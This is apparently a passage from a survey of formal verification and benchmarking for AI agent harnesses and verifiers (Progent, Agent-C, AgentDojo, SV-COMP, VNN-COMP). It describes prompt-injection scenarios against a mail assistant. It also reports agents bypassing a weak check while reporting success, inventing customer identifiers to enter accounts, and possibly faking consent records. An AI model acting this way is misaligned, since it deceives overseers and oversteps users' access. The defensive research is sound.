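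### VeriBench's paired programs

The proof-writing benchmark VeriBench has a useful design for items about code. Of its 884 tasks, 227 are based on an MIT computer security course, and each of these pairs a vulnerable function with a safe one. The reference specification is supposed to distinguish the two.

In one pair, a function copies a sequence of bytes, *src*, into a target, *dst*. The safe version compares the lengths first and refuses if the source is too long. With "none" as the result of a refusal, the theorem reads

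copy(dst, src) ≠ none → length(src) ≤ length(dst)

A few unit tests on short inputs would not reveal a function that skipped the comparison, whereas the theorem covers every input.

The example also shows how easily a pair of programs can fail as a test of verifiers. The vulnerable version copies one byte at a time, and Python stops it with an error when the target is full, so it never completes an oversized copy either. If the translation into Lean turns that error into "none", both versions satisfy the theorem. The vulnerable version has already overwritten the target when it stops, but the theorem does not cover this difference. A function that refuses every copy would also satisfy the theorem. Before using such a pair, a benchmark designer should confirm that the vulnerable version violates the specification and the other version satisfies it, and add a second theorem that requires copies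 to succeed when they fit.

Miranda and colleagues had a language model draft each reference solution, which a person then reviewed. The problems reviewers found most often were duplicate theorems under different names and theorems that would hold for any program. The reference set is unfinished. The team says every reference theorem has a complete proof, but it also reports a rate of about 0.57 for open proofs.

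The agents' results also suggest that the specification is the difficult part. OpenAI's Codex produced files that Lean accepted for every task, but a language model estimated that Codex's theorems covered only about 10% of what the reference theorems require. The shortfall is large, but the exact percentage is uncertain because, in a related check, another language model's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.61.

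The same design would suit harness code. A pair could consist of the three lines that lose track of an approval when the connection drops and a version that cancels the approval first. Both would come with the same specification. A third version could be a harness that never sends anything, to catch a specification that doesn't require useful work.

### Machine-checked parts of a harness

A few components that belong in a harness have machine-checked proofs. *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's persistent memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. Without protection, a stranger could use an email to plant a note with a false address for a supplier, and the mail assistant might use that address weeks later.

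The Lean proofs cover an executable interpreter for a single user. They show that two matched runs produce the same outgoing actions, replies and protected memory contents, even if the pasted text differs. This property resembles noninterference, with untrusted text in place of the secret. Writing the proofs led to corrections in the specification, and the documentation lists ten differences between the Lean version and the design on paper. No machine-checked proof covers the protocol for sharing trust among many users, the probability bounds, or the limits on how often the system may ask for confirmation.

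Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing permission rules. Its developers wrote a version of the rule evaluator in Lean and proved, among other things, that it denies any request that no rule permits, and that a single forbidding rule overrides all permitting ones. The evaluator that customers run is a separate program in Rust. The developers compared the two on large numbers of random requests but did not prove them equivalent. The tests are good evidence that the programs agree, but they could miss a rare difference. The proofs also don't cover whether the facts in a request are true. If the mail harness wrongly listed an old approval as unused, Cedar would apply its rules correctly and permit the second mail.

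### When an assumption fails

Verified software can still fail because an assumption behind its proof is false. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes a fuzz test of a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The test found a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in Lean's runtime, the ordinary software on which compiled Lean programs depend. The zlib proof had assumed that the runtime was correct. The Ethereum Foundation lists this assumption for one of its own proofs, along with the description of the processor, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements. A benchmark item needs a similar list, because the right verdict on the verified zlib depends on whether the system description includes the runtime.

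Engineers can reduce the number of assumptions a proof depends on, but they can't eliminate them all. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check the answers of SMT solvers and similar tools, so the proofs about the tested Rust code no longer depended on the solver being right. They still depended on the core of each proof checker, the compilers, a few programs that read input files, and the specifications.

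Specifications are sometimes wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) examined Cryspen's verified cryptographic library and reported three bugs, two of them in the specification of an encryption method called ML-KEM. According to Symbolic Software, one part of that specification computes a different function from the official standard. The proof that the code matches this part was *admitted*, meaning that an instruction made the checker accept it without proof, yet the documentation listed the part as verified. The code may still be correct, since the fault is in the specification. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen and had a reason to look for faults, but others can check its claim in the public files. A benchmark could guard against both problems by running each specification on the standard's published examples and rejecting proofs with admitted steps.

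*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports similar failures in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encoder was correct for only one of the sizes it was meant to support. A key-derivation function mixed up the order of the keys and still passed every proof obligation. In another case, the agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. A benchmark should therefore keep its scoring program out of reach of the agent being scored.

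Settings can also undo a rule that the code enforces. Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects, and TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a flaw that had been there for 21 years. One setting made clients prove their identity with a certificate. Another was meant to delay that check, but it switched the check off, and the software accepted both settings together without a warning. The mail harness could have the same fault if one setting required approvals and another, for overnight runs, suppressed all questions to the employee. A proof for the first setting alone would be valid and of no use at night. An item can avoid this by treating the settings as unknown inputs:

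for every configuration k: approvals are on in k → the approval rule holds

Ten on-off settings give only 1,024 configurations, which a verifier can cover easily.

Assumptions about deployment can also make a fault look worse than it is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview rated a bug in the workflow software Temporal Server as critical, while the software's maintainers rated it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The source code doesn't show who holds that credential. An item with the expected verdict "violated" must therefore specify the attacker's initial access, or two careful groups could disagree about it and both be right under their own assumptions.

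We cannot tell from these cases how often verified software fails, or whether it fails less often than other software, because nobody has counted the verified programs that work. People also choose which failures to examine and publish. Even in Anthropic's much larger search for bugs, outside firms reviewed only 1,900 of 23,019 candidates, and those 1,900 were probably not chosen at random.

A benchmark item could have stated each of the assumptions that failed here, but only if its designer had thought of the runtime, the admitted proof or the second setting beforehand. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that specifications in general have this limit, because designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

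## Experiments that enforce formal policies on running agents

A mail harness that never sent anything would satisfy the approval rule in every run, so a verifier would return "holds" even though the assistant was useless. Several groups have therefore built formal policies into working harnesses and measured how often the agent breaks the policy and how often it still finishes its task. The harness typically checks each tool call before running it and reports any refusal to the language model as an error message.

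### How different checks handle one tool call

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the inbox, and the stranger's message fools the language model. The assistant has opened the price list and now proposes to mail it to the stranger.

A *permission check* compares the call with a list of what the current task allows. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) expresses this list as rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the call. A call goes through only if it matches at least one allow rule and no forbid rule. Before the assistant reads any mail, a language model writes the rules from the employee's request. If the employee asked for a summary, the rules would allow only the tool that reads mail, so the harness would block the mail to the stranger.

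Some tasks turn out to need more permissions along the way. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's to-do mail lists, and the agent learns only from that mail that it has to post a summary on Slack. The language model therefore proposes an updated policy P′ when new information arrives. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an SMT solver tests whether

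A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

by looking for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If there is none, the harness adopts P′ automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore never grows without approval, even if an attacker controls what the language model proposes.

*Information-flow labels* track the data rather than the task. According to *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, FIDES tracks both confidentiality and integrity, which here means whether data come from a trusted source. In such a harness, the price list would be labeled "confidential" and the stranger's message "untrusted". Anything the language model wrote after reading both would carry both labels, and a rule against sending out such data would block the mail. The rule would also block an honest reply to a supplier if the assistant had read the stranger's message first. CaMeL separates control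 flow from data flow, so the stranger's message could fill in a value but not add the step that sends the mail.

A *temporal monitor* checks the order of events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of one such system, AgentSpec, as combinations of a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For the approval rule, the trigger would be any call to the send tool. The predicate would be true if the assistant had opened a confidential file and had no unused approval, and the action would reject the call. The mail to the stranger meets both conditions, so it would not go out.

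*Constrained generation* intervenes while the language model is still writing the call. Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. The language model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and the harness checks that each argument has the right type.
2. The harness looks up any facts that the specification mentions, such as who owns an order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the specification into logic. An SMT solver determines whether the trace can still continue in a way that satisfies the specification.
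4. If it can, the tool runs. If it cannot, or if the solver runs out of time, the harness discards the call and the language model tries again.

With an open-weight language model, the harness can delete just the faulty call and let the model continue from there. Commercial services do not allow this, so the harness has to resend the whole prompt. In tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, resending the prompt lowered success on retail tasks from 42.1% to 36.5%.

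Kamath and colleagues prove that a call accepted by Agent-C never turns a compliant trace into a non-compliant one. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. It also depends on what the developer writes. A simple version of the approval rule in Agent-C's language would be

Before(send(mail = m), secret_read, approve(mail = n), True)

This policy requires at least one approval before a mail goes out, so it still allows an approval to be reused, which was the fault in the first mail harness. Replacing "True" with "m = n" ties the approval to the text of the mail. The assistant then can't reuse it for a different mail, but could still send the same mail twice.

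Agent-C runs its solver during the task, whereas VeriGuard completes its proof before the agent starts and leaves only a quick check for the run. For the mail assistant, this would mean writing the approval check as a small function and proving that it returns "allow" only when the specification permits the mail. The harness would call this function before every tool call. The proof covers all inputs to the function, but, as with Cedar, the harness still has to supply the right ones.

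### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to measure both security and usefulness. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the benchmark records whether the agent achieves each. The *attack success rate* is the share of tests in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o completed 69.0% of tasks without an attack and 50.1% under attack, with an attack success rate of 47.7%. An agent can look secure because it is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. Command-R+, for example, had an attack success rate of 1.0% but completed only 25.4% of tasks without an attack.

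In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in usefulness. The initial policies, without any updates, reduced it to 2.5%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

These figures provide little evidence about Progent's formal guarantee, however. In the main tests, which Shi and colleagues designed as a worst case, the simulated user approved every request for more permissions, so the policy could expand whenever the language model proposed it. The low attack success rate therefore shows that the language model usually wrote good policies, but not that the SMT solver stopped bad ones.

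*Bounded Agents* (2026) compared a competing system with Progent, running both on the same language model and giving Progent handwritten policies. No attack succeeded against either system. Under attack, the competing system completed 58.8% of banking tasks and 86.7% of office tasks, compared with 59.7% and 88.5% for Progent. The competing system's developers ran both systems and did not release their Progent run files, so others can check only half of the comparison. The result also reveals a problem for a shared benchmark, because a test cannot show which system is more secure if no attack succeeds against either.

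Newer language models make this problem worse. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. A strict permission check reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The check also stopped seven tool calls that served the attacker, so the models had not ignored the attacks entirely, but there was no measured gain in security on this test.

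### Agent-C's conformance and task success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. They used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks and repeated each experiment three times. *Conformance* is the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the policy. Their measure of usefulness counts a task only if the agent completed it and obeyed the policy.

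| Language model | Tasks | Conformance without enforcement | Completed within policy, without enforcement | Completed within policy, AgentSpec | Completed within policy, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | Not tested | 80.5% |
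| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | Not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | Not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | Not tested | 42.8% |

Agent-C's conformance was 100% in every setting, as the theorem predicts, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Enforcement also did not reduce the number of tasks completed within the policy, which is more informative. The gains were large for the small language models and modest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which break the policy less often without enforcement. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, even though Agent-C's developers ran the comparison and wrote the AgentSpec rules.

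The team also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as a refund to a different account. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 retail tasks (29.4%). With Agent-C, no language model did so in any task. Because the attacker is the customer, these tasks do not test whether Agent-C withstands instructions hidden in data.

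The perfect conformance depends on how the experiment recorded consent. Some rules require the customer's explicit confirmation, which the agent records in the trace by calling an extra tool. If the language model called this tool when the customer had not agreed, Agent-C would find an approval in the trace and accept the next call. In the mail assistant, the harness prompts the employee and records the answer, so the record doesn't depend on the language model's account.

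In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the English retail policy into Agent-C's language. The generated specifications included some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B achieved the same conformance and task success with them as with the handwritten specifications. This result is more encouraging than the poor translation results in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, but the experiment covers only one policy, and errors that the 115 tasks never triggered would not have affected the scores.

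### Safe success rate and the "verifier tax"

The measure of usefulness in the Agent-C experiments is a *safe success rate*. Dantas and colleagues define it for a set of tasks T and a safety property φ as

SSR = |{t ∈ T : the agent completes t correctly and its trace satisfies φ}| / |T|

If an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks correctly but breaks the policy in 20 of those 70, its safe success rate is 50%. The rate falls both when the agent breaks the policy and when a check stops it from finishing a task.

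In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured it on the same τ-bench tasks and got much worse results. They tested two fairly small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. Some agents acted directly. Others had a planning step and a verifier that could reject a proposed action, explain why, and let the agent try again up to three times. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, not a formal verifier. In one version, its instructions also included rules from the written policy.

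The verifier intercepted up to 94% of the non-compliant actions, yet fewer than 5% of tasks ended in safe success in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the verifier tax, while Sah and colleagues use the term for the additional computation, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Both uses suggest that checking makes an agent less useful, but the detailed results do not support this:

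| Language model | Tasks | All completed tasks, no verifier | All completed tasks, policy verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

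The agents did poorly at these tasks with or without the verifier. Safe success was already close to zero without it, and adding it barely changed total task success, though it made the agents slower and more expensive. Among runs with a verifier, 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. The rate fell to 7.7% only when a run had both.

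The most common violation was inventing customer identifiers, which Sah and colleagues found in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one retail task without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and used the result to get into an account. The verifier could hardly have prevented such violations, because it was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity. This helps explain why it improved safety so little. Sah and colleagues propose using an ordinary program to reject any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session.

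The 94% interception rate is also hard to interpret. If 93.7% of the retail runs contained a violation that got through, and those violations were only the 6% that the verifier missed, the verifier must have rejected roughly 10,000 actions in those runs, but the study recorded only about 2,500 rejections in total. The interception rate must therefore count a narrower class of violations than the safety audit does, so it does not measure how much of the audited misbehaviour a verifier can stop.

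### Why the Carnegie Mellon study found no such cost

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon paper, reached a more favourable conclusion in its third study. The study ran three benchmarks, whose requirements the paper had already classified, with and without enforcement by checks written in ordinary program code. The policy was in the prompt in every run. In the runs without enforcement, the same checks recorded violations but did not block the calls.

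| Benchmark | Language model | Tasks | Runs with a violation, no enforcement | Completed, no enforcement | Completed, with enforcement | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench (airline) | GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% | Below 0.01 |

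The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if enforcement had no effect. The improvements on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while those on the airline tasks could easily be. Enforcement's advantage on MedAgentBench was not significant when compared with the original version of the benchmark, which gives the agent general tools for web requests instead of specific medical tools. The agent completed 64% of tasks in that version. Violations under enforcement were necessarily zero because the harness rejected every call that failed a check.

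With enforcement, agents completed between 48% and 72% of tasks, which is also their safe success rate for the rules that the code enforced. Sah and colleagues found safe success rates below 5% in most settings. Several differences in the studies' designs could account for this gap. Enforcement did not substantially reduce task completion in either study.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are much more capable than the two small open-weight models, but size alone cannot explain the difference in results. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the retail tasks within the policy under Agent-C, while the slightly larger GLM-4-9B completed 2.9% with its policy verifier.

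The Carnegie Mellon team used a corrected version of the airline benchmark and tasks for a car assistant and a medical assistant. Sah and colleagues used the original τ-bench and stopped conversations after 15 or 30 turns. More turns would probably have helped little, because GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing on retail tasks beyond 30. Their simulated customer was also a small language model, whereas Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference matters because a confused customer can make a task harder to complete.

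Program code checks the same condition every time, while a language model can misread its instructions. The Carnegie Mellon study counted only violations that its code could detect. The audit by Sah and colleagues searched separately for invented identifiers, which the verifier was unlikely to catch. That audit may have been too strict, since it marked almost every successful GPT-OSS-20B run as unsafe. The Carnegie Mellon checks may have missed some real violations. For example, to verify that a customer owns a ticket, the harness compares the ticket's owner with a customer number that the language model supplies, so an agent could pass by copying the number from the booking.

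*Feedback after a block.* The Carnegie Mellon team suggests that enforcement helped because the agent could see from the error message which rule it had broken and try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) supports part of this explanation with a case in which blocking an action prevented data damage that would have made the task impossible. But the agents in Sah and colleagues' study also received a reason for each rejection, and they rarely went on to finish safely. Informative feedback may help only if the language model is capable enough to use it.

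None of these experiments changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so how much each contributes is still unknown. Sah and colleagues' finding also has not been independently replicated, and Dantas and colleagues rate its certainty as very low. A shared suite could answer much of this question by running one agent on the same tasks with a code-based check and then with a language model verifier, and scoring both with the same audit.

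### Testing against proof

Supporters of proof distrust results such as Progent's 1.0% because the results depend on which attacks are tested. In *AutoDojo* (2026), for example, the defence PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. A proof about the harness avoids this weakness because it does not depend on what the messages contain.

Those who favour testing reply that an attack can succeed without violating the proved property. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not protect against two kinds of attack. One uses only tool calls that the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. The other changes what the agent tells the user, for example by making it give a false summary. A test that checks the outcome could reveal such an attack even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

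A harness needs both proofs and tests because they address different failures. Proofs are better for rules that can be stated exactly, while tests are better at finding missing rules and false assumptions. If an agent breaks a proven rule during testing, the formal model, an assumption or the harness code must be wrong, and the trace shows where to look.

One test in *Bounded Agents* comes closer to the assumptions of a proof. It simulates a fully compromised language model by injecting the attacker's tool calls directly, so the result does not depend on whether a message persuades the model. This resembles the unrestricted chooser in the mail assistant's formal model, but the test tries only the calls on its list. Some attacks failed even without a defence because the agent had not yet retrieved the data that the attacker wanted. A benchmark that used this method would have to exclude these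 attacks to avoid crediting the defence with stopping them.

### What a running agent can reveal

A verdict on a formal model does not measure how much legitimate work a policy blocks. Two mail harnesses could both have the verdict "holds" for the approval rule while one blocked far more legitimate replies than the other. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between applicability and safety for a program that checks shell commands and file edits before they run. *Applicability* is the share of actions that the checker admits and gets right. *Safety* is one minus the share of admitted actions that take effect but do something unintended. A stricter threshold usually improves safety but lowers applicability.

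Enforcement also made runs slower. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-32B, benign tasks took an average of 333 seconds without enforcement, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. Some of the extra time may come from agents continuing to work after a refusal, not just from the solver. For the mail assistant, the employee's attention may matter more than computing time. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo experiments, which seems manageable. But their simulated user accepted every request, so the main tests don't show whether a real employee would notice a dangerous one.

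These measurements apply only to the language model that produced them. On the airline tasks in the Carnegie Mellon study, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20% without any change to the harness. A proof that treats the model as an unrestricted chooser would still hold after such an upgrade, but the company would have to measure task success, delays and approval requests again.

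## What older verification benchmarks and competitions show

Researchers who work on AI agents mostly test their defences with their own policies and audits. Researchers who verify ordinary software have shared their tests since 2012 through a yearly contest, the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Similar contests and test suites exist for neural networks, cryptographic protocols and programs that handle secrets.

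### How SV-COMP works

An SV-COMP task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 15th edition, which had 36,402 tasks in C and 1,731 in Java. Each C task uses one of only six properties: the program never calls a given function, uses memory safely, frees all its memory before it ends, never overflows a signed integer, never lets two threads interfere with each other's data, or always terminates.

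The first property covers far more than it seems to, because a designer can write almost any rule about a single run into the program itself. For the mail assistant, the harness could contain this line just before it sends a mail:

```
if secret_read and not unused_approval: error()
```

The approval rule then becomes "the program never calls `error`", and a verifier needs no special support for approvals. Noninterference is harder to express this way, because the program would have to contain two copies of the harness.

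Each verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processing units per task. During a training phase, teams submit their tools repeatedly, and the organizers run them and show everyone the results. Teams then fix their tools or report faulty tasks. The organizers freeze the tasks about two weeks before this phase ends. Teams can still challenge a task after the final runs, and the organizers exclude any task that changed after the freeze. Teams do much of the label checking because a wrong label can lose them points.

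The number of C tasks grew from 33,353 in 2025, and the 74 verifiers were the most so far. Twenty-nine of them no longer have an active team, but the organizers still run them. Teams don't need their own computing time to take part. The final verification runs used 9 years of processor time and the training runs another 53, and one of the competition's stated aims is to help groups that could not afford such experiments. Teams can also win medals and publish a paper about their tool in the proceedings of TACAS, the conference that hosts the competition. Huawei paid prizes of 500 to 3,000 euros in one category. Intel released the source code of a security-critical firmware module and helped turn it into tasks, which now number 836.

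An agent suite could copy most of this, but it would need funding for computers. Tasks that call a commercial language model would add a fee for every run, unlike tasks about the harness alone.

SV-COMP's tasks are public, so teams can tune their tools to them. The results therefore do not show how much of a tool's success would carry over to unseen programs. The organizers also run *meta verifiers*, which choose among existing verifiers and pass on the answer, but leave them out of the rankings. The tasks are still hard enough to be useful, since the best verifier in the largest category solved 8,053 of 14,375.

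The results also seem repeatable. In *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023*, Gerhold and Hartmanns (2023) reran part of that year's competition on the organizers' computers and got the same ranking, with small differences in the scores.

### Witnesses and the programs that check them

A verifier could often be right by luck because there are only two possible answers. SV-COMP therefore requires a witness wherever a suitable format exists, and separate programs called *validators* check it. A correct verdict earns no points unless a validator confirms the witness. The hardware model checking competition also requires witnesses, according to *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026).

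A witness for "violated" leads the validator to the fault. In SV-COMP's newer format, it is a list of waypoints, each with a place in the source code and a condition that must be true there. For the faulty mail harness, the witness could be the sequence read file, ask for approval, send, send. A witness for "holds" typically contains invariants, which for the repaired harness could be "whenever A is true, U is true". The validator would only have to check this invariant for the starting state and the four tool calls, which an SMT solver can do almost instantly.

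*SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) defines a format for verification tasks in which a witness is text that combines with the original task to make a new one, so any verifier that reads the format can also validate witnesses. This would suit a young field with few tools, where no one can be expected to write separate validators.

The witness rule has a large effect on the results. In SV-COMP's largest category, the verifier ESBMC-kind made no mistakes and earned points on 7,273 tasks. It was also right on another 2,456, but no validator confirmed its witnesses for those tasks. The winner, CPAchecker, earned points on 8,053 tasks and had 365 unconfirmed answers, so ESBMC-kind came second despite giving more correct verdicts. Its unconfirmed witnesses weren't necessarily bad, because the validators may have been too weak to check them.

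Until 2025, validators had 15 minutes of processor time to check each correctness witness, the same as the verifier had for the task. The organizers cut this to 5 minutes in 2026 to encourage witnesses that make the check much easier than the original problem. With a generous limit, a verifier could in principle submit a nearly empty witness and leave the validator to find the proof again.

Validators make mistakes too, so SV-COMP has scored them since 2023. Few of the 229,118 witnesses that verifiers produced for C programs in 2026 have a known status. For the rest, the organizers take the majority's answer as the expected one if at least two validators reach a decision and at least 75% of them agree. Beyer and Strejček warn that the resulting error counts are not completely objective. Many of the tools also use the same solvers, so a bug in one solver could cause several validators to make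 the same mistake.

SV-COMP has no usable format for correctness witnesses about memory safety, or about programs with arrays or floating-point numbers, so it accepts verdicts without a witness in those cases. An agent benchmark suite would initially have no witness format for noninterference either, and its designers would have to create one or accept unchecked answers.

### What the score rewards

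SV-COMP has used the same points since 2021:

| Verifier's answer | Property holds | Property is violated |
|---|---|---|
| "Holds" | +2 | −32 |
| "Violated" | −16 | +1 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

*Benchmarking of Java Verification Tools at the Software Verification Competition (SV-COMP)* (2018) explains that "holds" carries a higher reward and penalty because proving a program correct is usually harder than finding a bug. Another, more practical argument for the higher penalty is that a wrong proof may stop people from looking for the bug, whereas a false alarm takes time to investigate.

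Suppose a verifier has no proof but estimates that the property holds with probability p. If no witness is required, its expected scores are

"holds": 2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

"violated": (1 − p) − 16p = 1 − 17p

Answering "holds" therefore raises the expected score only if p is above 16/17, or about 94%, and answering "violated" does so only if p is below 1/17, or about 6%. Between these values, the verifier should answer "unknown". Although proofs count for more, both answers require the same confidence because each penalty is 16 times the matching reward.

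These penalties discourage guessing but do not eliminate wrong proofs. JBMC produced 13 wrong proofs and still won the Java category because it also had 1,033 correct answers. A company relying on a verdict of "holds" would need to see the number of wrong proofs separately from the total score.

The penalties can also make a useful tool look worthless. Infer, an open-source bug finder from Meta that ran without an active team, scored −131,447 in one category. Developers may accept a bug finder that misses many bugs, but SV-COMP counts a "holds" answer for a buggy program as a wrong proof. The competition has separate rankings that count only "violated" or only "holds" answers, which is fairer to specialized tools.

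The division into categories matters as much as the points. If a verifier scores sᵢ in category i, which has nᵢ tasks, its combined score over k categories is

(s₁/n₁ + … + s_k/n_k) · (n₁ + … + n_k)/k

Every category therefore has the same weight, however many tasks it contains. This decided the overall C ranking in 2026:

| | UAutomizer | CPAchecker |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 16,550 | 21,632 |
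| False alarms | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong proofs | 3 | 0 |
| Score | 31,472 | 27,979 |

CPAchecker solved more tasks and made fewer mistakes, but UAutomizer won. CPAchecker's biggest lead was in the category with 14,375 tasks, while UAutomizer scored more than twice as many points as CPAchecker on termination, which has 2,146 tasks. A plain sum of points would have put CPAchecker ahead by about 35,500 to 28,000.

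Weighting categories equally is still sensible for an agent suite. A designer can generate hundreds of approval rules from one template, and without equal weights these would outweigh a few difficult items on noninterference. But with equal weights, the choice of categories can change the winner, so designers should fix the categories before any results are known.

### Neural networks: settling disputes without known answers

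SV-COMP tasks come with expected verdicts. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which began in 2020, usually has none. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its rules. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image x′ close to a given image x:

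for all x′: |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i → class(x′) = class(x)

A correct answer, whether "holds" or "violated", earns 10 points, and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must supply an input that breaks the property, and the organizers run the network on it. If the output breaks the property, the tool that answered "holds" was wrong; otherwise, the "violated" answer counts as wrong.

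This procedure takes little work and requires no trust in either tool, but it is complicated by the rounding computers do when they check specifications written in exact numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a property covers inputs up to 1, and the network misbehaves only at 1.00001. The verdict "holds" is correct, but a counterexample at 1.00001 could also be accepted, so two opposite answers would both earn points.

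In 2026 the organizers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organizers don't penalize other tools for answering "holds". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network, so they used one fixed version of it.

The same method should work well for agent harnesses. The organizers could feed the tool calls from a counterexample into the harness, in place of the language model's output, and check whether the harness sends the second mail. Tool calls don't need rounding, but the replay needs the same inbox, the same answers from the employee and the same timing, or a valid counterexample might fail. A counterexample to noninterference would need two replays that differ only in the secret.

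VNN-COMP's history also shows that a common format needs a precise syntax and a standard parser, the program that reads a specification file. All networks use the ONNX file format, and all specifications use the VNN-LIB language. The first version of VNN-LIB had neither a precise syntax nor a standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. The second version, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages. Every benchmark in the main track came with a version in the new format, and the tools could handle most of them. An agent suite could avoid several years of this trouble by publishing a parser with its first items.

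Participants have more influence in VNN-COMP than in SV-COMP. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of them vote for it. This probably makes taking part more attractive, but it also lets entrants favour problems that their own tools can solve. Benchmarks with less support go into a second track, which is scored separately. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that, as another safeguard, teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test sets.

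The 2025 competition had eight teams and the 2026 one had eleven. Renting computers for all of them has become expensive, so the organizers published their evaluation software, and teams can now test on their own machines before they submit.

### Hidden counterexamples

VNN-COMP's rule catches a wrong "holds" result only if some tool finds a counterexample. If every tool misses the violation, they all earn 10 points for the same mistake. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks in which its designers planted faults.

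Verifiers often begin with a quick search for inputs that the network gets wrong, and start the slower proof only if the search fails. A fault that is easy to find would therefore test the search and not the proof. SoundnessBench uses networks trained to give wrong answers on chosen inputs but correct and stable answers nearly everywhere else. It contains 206 of these planted counterexamples, which can be kept hidden from verifier developers. A verifier that cannot find the fault should return "unknown". If it returns "holds", the hidden input proves that the verifier is unsound.

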